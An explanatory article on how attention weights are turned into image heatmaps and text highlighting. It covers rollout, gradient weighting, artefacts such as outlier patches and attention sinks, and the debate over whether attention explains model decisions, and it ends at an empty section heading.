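# How well people understand attention maps over images, compared with highlighted words in text

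## What attention-based explanations are and how understanding is tested

An attention-based explanation is a display of attention weights, which are numbers an AI model computes while it processes an image or a text. Each weight expresses how much one part of the input contributed to a step of the computation. The display is usually a heatmap over an image, with bright colours where the weights are high, or shading behind the words of a text. Researchers and developers show people these displays hoping they will see why the model gave its answer and notice when they shouldn't trust it. Only experiments with people can determine whether they do, and whether they do so better with words than with images.

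In one invented example, a model that sorts photographs by the animal in them receives a picture of a dog on a lawn and outputs "dog". The heatmap highlights the dog's head and, more faintly, a ball beside it. In another, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative receives "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and outputs "positive". The word "superb" is shaded dark, "drags" is lighter, and the rest have almost no shading. A person who looks at either display will form some idea of how the model works, and that idea may be right or wrong.

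Both models would probably be transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer processes its input in units called tokens. In a text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, so the review comes to about eight. In an image, it is usually a patch, a small square of the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a standard transformer could classify images by processing patches of each picture as if they were words. Such models are called vision transformers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra token in front, the classification token, which stands for no part of the picture. The model's label comes from that token's final state.

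In an attention layer, the model recomputes each token as a mixture of the tokens in the input. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much token $i$ draws on token $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$, the query, is a list of numbers that the model computes from token $i$, and $k_j$, the key, is a list of the same length that it computes from token $j$. Their product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is a score, which is high when the two lists match. Both lists have length $d_k$, and dividing the score by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps it from growing so large that training stalls. The exponential function, $\exp$, makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all $n$ tokens makes the weights for token $i$ add up to 1. These last two steps are called the softmax. The model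 then multiplies each token's value, a third list of numbers, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the scaling. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.42, although its own score has not changed. An attention weight is therefore a share of a fixed total, and dark shading on a word means only that its share is larger than those of the other words.

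A transformer repeats this calculation many times. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' smallest model has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of weights, called heads. One photograph therefore produces 144 sets, and whoever builds the display has to combine them or choose among them. An attention map is a heatmap over an image made from such weights, often those that the classification token gives to the patches. Text highlighting shades or marks words according to an importance score, which may or may not be an attention weight.

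### Where the practice came from

People read these weights as explanations before transformers existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes an English-to-French system that computed, for each French word, a set of weights over the English words. The paper shows the weights as a grid, with English along one side, French along the other and lighter squares for higher weights. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", so the light squares run backwards there, and "zone" lines up with "Area", two words further on. Bahdanau and colleagues took the grid to show which English words mattered most for each French one, and anyone who knows both languages can check it.

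A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to images in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Their model wrote captions, and for each word it computed 196 weights, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. The cells were overlapping regions from an older type of image network, not yet patches. Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph as a white glow. They found that the glow matched human intuition very strongly, and that it gave an idea of what had gone wrong when a caption contained mistakes.

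In both papers, the researchers inspected examples themselves and did not measure what other people understood from the displays. Each weight also belonged to a particular output word, so a reader could check whether the high weights for "frisbee" fell on the frisbee. Most of that check is lost with a classifier, which outputs one label for the whole input. The practice of displaying attention weights still spread to classifiers. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed attention maps and reported that the high weights fell on regions relevant to the class.

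### Heatmaps that do not come from attention

A saliency map is any heatmap that marks the image areas said to matter to a model's output, whether or not it uses attention weights. The most relevant method here is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They built it for convolutional networks, which are image models that pass small filters over the picture and need no attention layers.

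The user of Grad-CAM first picks a class, such as "dog". Grad-CAM then takes the network's last layer of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the picture a pattern appeared. It computes the gradient of the "dog" score, which is how much the score would change if the values in each grid changed slightly. It averages the gradient over each grid to get one importance number per feature map, adds up the maps in proportion to those numbers and sets anything negative to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in two common networks, which becomes the heatmap. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the user can pick "cat" instead, and the bright area moves to the cat. Users can't pick a class this way with plain attention weights, because the model computes them once and uses them for all its class scores.

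Papers use these names inconsistently. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses "attention maps" for both Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention maps from Grad-CAM, and its results support doing so. On medical images, attention maps generally explained the model better than Grad-CAM did, but worse than methods designed specifically for transformers.

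Most experiments on how people understand image explanations used gradient-based saliency maps rather than attention maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in image classification and related tasks. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of them, and the next most common methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, also use gradients. The models were mostly convolutional, with the ResNet family alone in 42.6% of the studies. Participants see much the same thing with either kind of map, a coloured blob on a photograph. Findings about how people interpret the blob therefore probably apply to attention maps too, but findings about whether it was in the right place do not.

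Highlights in text also come from a mixture of methods. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes the usual display, in which different colours or shades stand for degrees of importance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists methods for producing the scores behind the shades, including deleting or replacing words and watching the output, gradients, simple stand-in models, Shapley values (an averaging scheme from game theory) and attention weights. Readers can't tell from the shading alone which method was used.

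### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be "good" in several senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused two of them, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility in a more precise sense, as agreement with the words or regions that a person would consider relevant. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is how much an explanation helps a person do something, such as predict the model's output or catch its errors.

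Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation is useful but completely unfaithful. A system shades words in a text to explain a model's answers. It shades random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the shaded punctuation unconvincing, so they distrust the model when it is wrong and make better decisions, even though the shaded tokens had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The shading helps because it is more plausible when the model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such correlation between plausibility and accuracy, however weak, will improve people's performance whether or not the explanation is faithful.

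An implausible explanation can also be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Few people would consider a hairstyle relevant evidence, but the heatmaps led the researchers to an imbalance in their training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the pictures and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, which suggests that the heatmaps had revealed a real problem.

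People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far its confidence drops. They still disagree about how faithful attention weights are. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

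### What the experiments ask people to do

Some researchers ask participants to rate explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks that had both classified the image correctly, and asked them to rate the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2. The workers favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 with a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, and by 1.00 with an older gradient method. Ratings can therefore reflect real differences between models. But they are a poor guide to usefulness because, as Müller points out, a method that gets higher ratings than another can still do worse when researchers measure performance.

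In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output. For the film review, the participant says "positive" or "negative" and scores a point for matching the model, even where the model is wrong. If a model is right nine times in ten, a participant who is good at judging film reviews will match it about nine times in ten without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test items between correct and incorrect outputs. They also required a prediction for every item, and they kept the items with explanations separate from the test items so that participants could not get the answer from the explanation.

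*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) describes one such test. Participants first saw 20 reviews with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted the output for 10 new reviews. Then they studied examples with explanations and predicted the same 10 again. The study attributes any improvement to the explanations, although seeing the same reviews twice might also produce some. The explanations had no general benefit.

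Other versions show the explanation during the test. In the preregistered experiment of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants made 20 predictions with the explanation visible and only the model's output hidden. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which people predicted the output from the explanation alone. Results from these tests are hard to compare with results from tests without explanations, which measure what people have learned about the model in general rather than what they can get from a single display. Another design is counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original input, its output and the explanation. With the film review, the participant might have to predict the output when "superb" is changed to "decent".

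In failure prediction, the participant says only whether the model will be right or wrong. If there are two possible labels and the participant knows the correct one, this is equivalent to forward simulation. With many labels the tasks differ, because a participant can expect an error without knowing which wrong label the model will give. Researchers have used both tasks in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image and can be wrong in many ways.

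Joint decisions are closer to how people would use a model at work. The participant sees the image or text, the model's output and the explanation, and then gives their own answer, such as the species of a bird. The result means little without a comparison group that saw the output but no explanation. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, which covers all these kinds of task, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation, and the other 21 cannot show whether a heatmap is better than none. Some studies count how often people agree with the model, which measures reliance, but more agreement means more mistakes when the model is wrong.

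Success in one test does not guarantee success in another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats helping people predict what the model will do as a minimal requirement for an explanation, but acknowledges that people who can predict this may still not make better decisions with the model. Conversely, a participant who can name the bird unaided will do well in a joint decision even if they don't understand the heatmap.

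## How attention weights become an image map or highlighted text

A model computes far more attention weights than any display can show. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, studied a visual question answering model, which responds to questions such as "What kind of truck is this?" by picking one of 3,129 answers. The model turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which gives 49 tokens. It adds 36 tokens for objects that another network has located in the picture, and 30 for the words of the question, with zeros in the unused places. That makes 115 tokens. In each of 4 layers, each of 12 heads computes a weight from every token to every token:

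$$4\times 12\times 115\times 115 = 634{,}800$$

The attention map shows 49 numbers, one for each cell of the grid. Ray and colleagues ignore the first three layers. In the last layer, they keep only the weights on the 49 cells and average them over all 12 heads and all 115 tokens, so each number on the map is the mean of 1,380 weights. This leaves out the weights on the question words and on the 36 object tokens, although the object tokens also stand for parts of the picture. If the model gave a large weight to the object token for the truck, the map would not show it.

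Text highlights are usually made in a similar way. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) highlighted words in medical abstracts that a transformer called XLNet had sorted by type of study. They averaged the last layer's attention weights over the heads to give each word an importance score. This averaging also discards a lot of information, but every word in the abstract still has its own score, while the question-answering model has only 49 scores for a whole photograph.

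### Choosing layers, heads and tokens

Developers often use the last layer because it is closest to the output, but tokens have mixed by then. After a few layers, the token at the position of the word "key" also contains information from the other words in the sentence, so a high weight on that position isn't necessarily a high weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this in a small six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct answer changed. The classification token's weights correlated with these changes at 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. After the third layer, the weights were almost uniform.

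Heads also differ from one another. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found heads in which each patch attends to itself whatever the picture shows, and others that respond only to patches containing the object. When they removed heads one at a time, removing an important head could change its own layer's output a lot but the final prediction very little, because later heads compensated. A plain average counts all of these heads equally. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that such averaging blurs informative patterns. Their method discards every score that isn't well above its head's mean before combining the heads. The resulting maps are sharper than averaged ones, but partly because the method deletes the weaker scores.

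Some developers choose layers and heads by looking at the maps they produce. Ray and colleagues did this with a held-out set of images, and they describe it as common practice. Choosing this way favours maps that look sensible, even if they don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

An attention map also depends on which token's weights it shows. In a vision transformer with 196 patches and a classification token, each head produces a table of 197 rows and 197 columns, and each row holds one token's weights. Maps for classifiers usually show the classification token's row, since the label comes from that token. Some vision transformers have no classification token, and for those, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) averaged all the rows in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. An averaged map shows which patches the tokens draw on in general, while a single row shows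 what one token draws on. The two maps can look quite different, and readers can't tell from the heatmap alone which one they are seeing.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back through the layers to the original input. It has to take account of a feature of transformers called the residual connection: each layer adds its result to what the token already contained, so a token keeps part of its old content. Rollout treats the old content and the new mixture as equal halves. If $W_l$ is the table of weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, in which each token draws only on itself, then

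$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1},\qquad \tilde A_1 = A_1$$

The last table, $\tilde A_L$ for a model with $L$ layers, estimates how much each final token draws on each input token.

Take an invented model with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, a patch showing a dog and a patch showing lawn. In layer 1, every token gives a weight of 0.2 to the classification token, 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the lawn. Halving these and adding 0.5 for each token's own content gives

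$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the classification token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to the dog and 0.6 to the lawn. A map of the last layer alone would therefore highlight the lawn. With the residual connection, this row becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Only the classification token's row matters for the map, so the other rows of layer 2 can be left out. Multiplying gives

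$$(0.6,\;0.1,\;0.3)\,A_1=(0.40,\;0.35,\;0.25)$$

The dog patch now scores higher than the lawn patch. Its score of 0.35 is the sum of three paths. After layer 1, the classification token already contains some information from the dog patch (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). In layer 2, it draws on the dog patch directly (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) and on the lawn patch, which by then also contains some information from the dog patch (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

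In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the last-layer correlation with the word-replacement scores was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The gain nearly disappeared in a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They also proposed a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. Attention flow takes much longer to compute, and rollout became the more common choice. According to *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the maps in their original vision transformer paper.

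The rollout formula uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the changes a transformer makes to each token's content between attention steps, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention passes information along, and does not claim that it tracks the tokens' contents. In models that write text one token at a time, as chatbots do, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which biases rollout toward the opening words because they collect extra weight at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before applying rollout.

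### Gradient-weighted attention

Like raw attention weights, rollout gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) solved this by using gradients as Grad-CAM does, but computing them for each attention weight instead of each feature map.

A few months later, the same three researchers presented a simpler version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). For each layer it computes

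$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big]$$

where $A$ is a head's table of weights, $\nabla A$ is the table of gradients for the chosen class, $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and $^{+}$ sets negative results to zero. The method then builds up a relevance table $R$, which starts as the identity matrix, and updates it at each layer by adding $\bar A R$. The 2020 version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. It obtains that score by passing the class score backwards through the whole network and dividing it among the inputs at every step, so it also covers the parts of the model that rollout ignores.

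In the dog example, the last layer gave 0.6 to the lawn and 0.2 to the dog. A little more weight on the lawn might lower the "dog" score, with a gradient of −0.5, while a little more on the dog might raise it, with a gradient of 2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −0.3 for the lawn and 0.4 for the dog. The method then sets negative values to zero, so only the dog is highlighted. For the class "golf course", the signs might be reversed, and the map would highlight the lawn. The map therefore shows evidence against a class in the same way as an irrelevant part of the picture.

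Chefer and colleagues tested their 2020 method on 4,276 photographs in which the objects had hand-drawn outlines. They counted the pixels that each map correctly classified as object or background. The last layer's raw weights classified 67.8% correctly, rollout 73.5% and the new method 79.7%. Applying the new weighting to the last layer alone reached 78.3%, so most of the improvement came from the weighting rather than from combining layers. Maps score higher on this test when they cover the whole object, which is what a person would expect to see but may differ from what the model used.

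The 2021 version also handles models that process images and text together. In a model that puts both kinds of token into one sequence, the classification token's row in the relevance table holds a score for every image region and every word of the question. A developer can use the same calculation to produce a heatmap and text highlighting, which would allow a fair comparison of the two displays. According to *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, most later methods for transformers also use gradients.

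### Rescaling, enlarging and merging

Attention weights sum to 1, so they are small when there are many tokens. With 196 patches the average is about 0.005, and on a colour scale from 0 to 1 the whole map would look blank. Display software therefore usually stretches the scores, so that the lowest gets the palest colour and the highest gets the strongest. Viewers then can't tell how different the scores were. If every patch has a weight between 0.0050 and 0.0052, the stretched map has the same range of colours as one in which a single region holds half the total. Shaded words have the same problem. After stretching, the nearly uniform weights in the upper layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model would seem to clearly favour some words over others. In the rollout example, the dog would get the strongest colour and the lawn the palest, although their scores were 0.35 and 0.25.

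An image map then has to be enlarged to the size of the picture. Chefer and colleagues drop the classification token, arrange the 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation. The interpolation places each score at the centre of its patch and fills every other pixel with a weighted average of the nearest scores. If two neighbouring patches have scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the pixels between them get values such as 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. The model did not compute these in-between values. All 50,176 pixels are still based on only 196 scores, and with a 7 by 7 grid each score would cover 32 by 32 pixels.

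The enlarged map looks more detailed than it is. Its colours fade smoothly across the dog's ear, so a viewer might take the edge of the coloured area for a boundary that the model found. But a patch that contains part of the ear and part of the lawn has one score for both. Plain squares would make the true resolution obvious, though the picture would look cruder. Running the model on a larger image than usual adds real detail. Baxevanakis and colleagues used images of 800 by 800 pixels, which for 16-pixel patches means 2,500 scores instead of 196.

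Text needs no enlargement, but many models split long or rare words into pieces, so a developer has to merge the pieces' scores. Suppose a model splits "superb" into "sup" and "erb", with weights of 0.10 and 0.06, and keeps "drags" whole, with a weight of 0.12. Adding the pieces gives "superb" 0.16, making it the darkest word. Averaging them gives it 0.08 and taking the higher one gives it 0.10, so "drags" is darker either way. Adding keeps the total at 1, but it tends to give higher scores to words with many pieces, which in a medical abstract are often the technical terms. Each word is shaded evenly under any of these rules, so the shading doesn't show readers which one the developer chose. Carvallo and colleagues do not specify which rule they used for their word scores.

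### Bright patches on empty background

Even a carefully made attention map can have bright spots where the picture shows nothing of interest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such spots in most of the vision transformers they examined, including the widely used OpenCLIP, DeiT-III and DINOv2, but not in an older model, DINO. The spots were mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

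The tokens at these spots had a norm about ten times larger than normal. The norm is the overall magnitude of the numbers that represent a token. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of the tokens were outliers of this kind, or about six in a 16 by 16 grid.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens and found that outliers held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, but more about the whole image. A classifier could identify the patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. It could identify the type of aircraft in the photograph 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens as storage. That would explain why the classification token draws on them. The high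 weight is real, but its position on the map is misleading because the outlier holds information about the whole image.

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model somewhere else to store this information. A register is an extra token that corresponds to no part of the picture, and the model discards it at the end. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to clear the visible spots. They used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

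Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a handful of neurons, fewer than ten in one OpenCLIP model. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the bright spots to any patches they chose. Moving the spots into an extra token outside the image gave clean maps without retraining the model. Switching the neurons off instead reduced the model's accuracy at classifying images by about 20%, so the model relies on the stored information, although that information can be stored almost anywhere.

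In a 2026 retest, Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the maps of DINOv2, the only model in their comparison with an available version that had registers. They also corrected the original account in two respects. Darcet and colleagues had found outliers only in the larger DINOv2 models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in several small models of other families. They also found that a bright spot on an attention map did not always belong to a token with a large norm, so a developer who filters tokens by norm will miss some bright spots.

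Because of the stretching, a few outliers can also make the rest of the map too faint to read. Suppose an empty patch has a weight of 0.20 and the patches on a dog's head have 0.02 each. The empty patch gets the full colour and the head gets a tenth of it, which is hard to see on a photograph. Baxevanakis and colleagues say that artefacts make attention maps hard to interpret because the remaining patches have values too low to show clearly.

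### Attention sinks in text and in vision-language models

Similarly, language models give large weights to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that opens the input, full stops, commas and line breaks. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Earlier work, summarised in *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found that sinks contribute very little to the model's predictions despite their weights.

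Developers can easily hide some sinks. Chefer and colleagues leave the classification token and the separators out of their displays, for both text and images. But this also hides how much weight those tokens held. If the opening marker holds 0.7 of the weight, all the visible words together hold 0.3. Once the display stretches the remaining scores, the reader sees a few dark words and cannot tell that most of the weight was on the marker.

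Kang and colleagues found sinks in images too. They studied vision-language models, which feed image tokens and words into one language model and answer in text. For each word, a developer can display the weights that the word's token gives to the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the map for "knife" should highlight the knife, and the map for "cup" should highlight the cup. The maps partly did this, but the same few irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, were also bright for every word. The tokens for these patches had extreme values at the same positions in their lists of numbers as the opening marker, which suggests that the language model treats both alike.

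Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sink patches. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches lowered it considerably. They also moved 60% of the sinks' weight to other image tokens in heads that seemed to focus on the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on one question-answering benchmark rose from 50.0 to 53.7. When they did this in all the heads, the model could no longer produce answers, evidently because some heads depend on having a sink.

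*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) disputes the claim that visual sinks are expendable, reporting that sinks which arise in the image encoder, the part that first processes the picture, play a crucial role once they reach the language model. This would fit Darcet and colleagues' finding that outlier patches store information about the whole image. It may also be compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, since they identified sinks by values typical of the language model, and those may not be the same tokens. Either way, a bright sink on the map is poor evidence that the model used what the picture shows at that spot.

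### Which artefacts a reader could recognise

These studies examined models and did not test whether lay people can spot the artefacts, but the displays give some indication. In the film review, a dark comma after "drags" would look odd to a reader, because commas hardly ever make a review positive. The reader might blame the display or the model, but is unlikely to accept the comma as a reason. Exclamation marks are harder to recognise as artefacts, since they can express enthusiasm. Line breaks are invisible, so readers would not notice a sink there. A developer can also remove punctuation with a short list of characters.

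No such list exists for patches. If a map of a dog photo has a bright spot on empty sky, the spot may be an artefact, or the model may be using the background to identify the animal, which would be a serious fault. Strange highlights do sometimes reveal real faults, as the hairstyles did in Selvaraju and colleagues' network for doctors and nurses. To tell which it is, the viewer would need, for example, a map from the same model with registers, or a test in which someone covers the patch and runs the model again. With a vision-language model, it would help to see maps for several words side by side, because a sink stays in the same place from word to word. A classifier's attention map doesn't allow this comparison.

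An outlier patch that fell on the dog would be the hardest to catch, because it would look like good evidence. This is probably uncommon in ordinary photographs, since Darcet and colleagues found that outliers tend to lie towards the edges of the picture, where there is usually only background. Enlarging the map also makes outliers harder to recognize. On the original grid, an outlier is a single bright square among dark ones, which might look suspicious, but interpolation turns it into a soft round glow much like the one on the dog's head.

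## Whether the map shows what the model used or what a person would look at

An attention map without artefacts can still be plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights a dog's head may convince people only because they would have looked there themselves. Researchers test faithfulness on the model, and test plausibility separately by comparing the map with records of what people look at or select.

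### Different weights, same answer

The dispute over attention as explanation began with text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to shading words by their attention weights and treating the dark ones as responsible for the output. They argued that if the weights explain the output, very different weights should produce a different output. They tested mainly recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along, so its list of numbers for each word also contains information about other words. A single attention layer then averages these lists, and the model computes its answer from the average.

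In one example, the model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, almost certainly negative, and put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for other attention weights that would give the same score. They found a set that favoured "was" and still produced 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. Shading the words by attention would therefore suggest that the score depended on "waste" under the first set of weights and on "was" under the second.

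Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let $s_i$ be the score the model would reach from word $i$'s list alone. Before the model converts it to a probability, the final score is a weighted average:

$$s=\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

The weights matter much less when every word's list already contains the answer. Suppose the network has spread the negative meaning of "waste" to its neighbours, so that "the", "waste" and "was" score −1.9, −2.1 and −2.0. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a combined score of −2.07, which is a 0.11 probability of a positive review. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give −2.00, which is a probability of 0.12. If the network had not spread anything, the scores might be 0, −2.5 and 0, and the same two sets of weights would give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.44.

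Jain and Wallace's other results fit this account. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that did not mix the words. The exception among the recurrent networks was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. A few words reveal the diagnosis, and when the model had found them, moving its attention elsewhere did change the output.

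These experiments show that a reader cannot infer from the shading alone that the dark words caused the model's answer, though the original weights may still be meaningful. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth, that a text may support several valid explanations, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Removing what the model attended to

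Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their main models had one attention layer over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences. They tested the second layer, so setting a weight to zero removed a whole sentence's contribution, usually from a document of ten sentences or fewer.

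Removing the top sentence nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, but often only slightly more. In 84% to 90% of documents across the four datasets, neither removal changed the label, probably partly because the sentences repeat information. If three sentences in a question mention football, the model can lose any one of them and still classify the question as sports. The small number of changed labels is therefore only weak evidence that the attention weights don't show what the model used.

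A second test deals with redundancy better. Serrano and Smith ranked items by importance in several ways, then removed them from the most important down until the label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after few removals. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

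This is stronger evidence against attention than it may seem, because the test was easy to pass. It measured only whether the weights rank the mixed lists correctly, not whether each list still represents the word or sentence at its position. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They tested only classification, and none of their models was a transformer.

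### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output number, and its success is unsurprising. It also set the weights independently of the layer that normally computes them. To show that the new weights are a real alternative to the original ones, one would need a trained model that produces them for all texts.

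Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained such models. The training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

for each text. The first term measures how far the new model's output $\hat y_a$ is from the original's output $\hat y_b$. The second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and the minus sign rewards a large distance. The number $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The new models did learn different weights while giving nearly the same outputs, but the weights were usually less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one new model classified as well as the original, with an average distance between the weights of 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69.

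They then gave both sets of weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. They argued that if the alternative weights were just as good an explanation, those weights should help this model just as much. On film reviews, the simple model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore pick out words that carry information about the sentiment, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on those words.

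Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all, by fixing all the weights to be equal and retraining. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another, so those models never needed attention and are poor tests of whether it explains anything. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these ordinary runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable. But if two equally good runs shade different words, a reader has little reason to trust the shading from either.

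Later work has questioned the trained competitors too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a model trained to copy another's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to pick up the same patterns in the data. A large distance may also mean that the new model found another valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. So the case for interchangeable weights is strongest where the model chooses between two labels, as in the film review example.

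Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They too advised against treating attention weights as the only faithful account of a model's decision. Researchers still disagree about how useful the weights are as a rough guide.

### Tests on newer models

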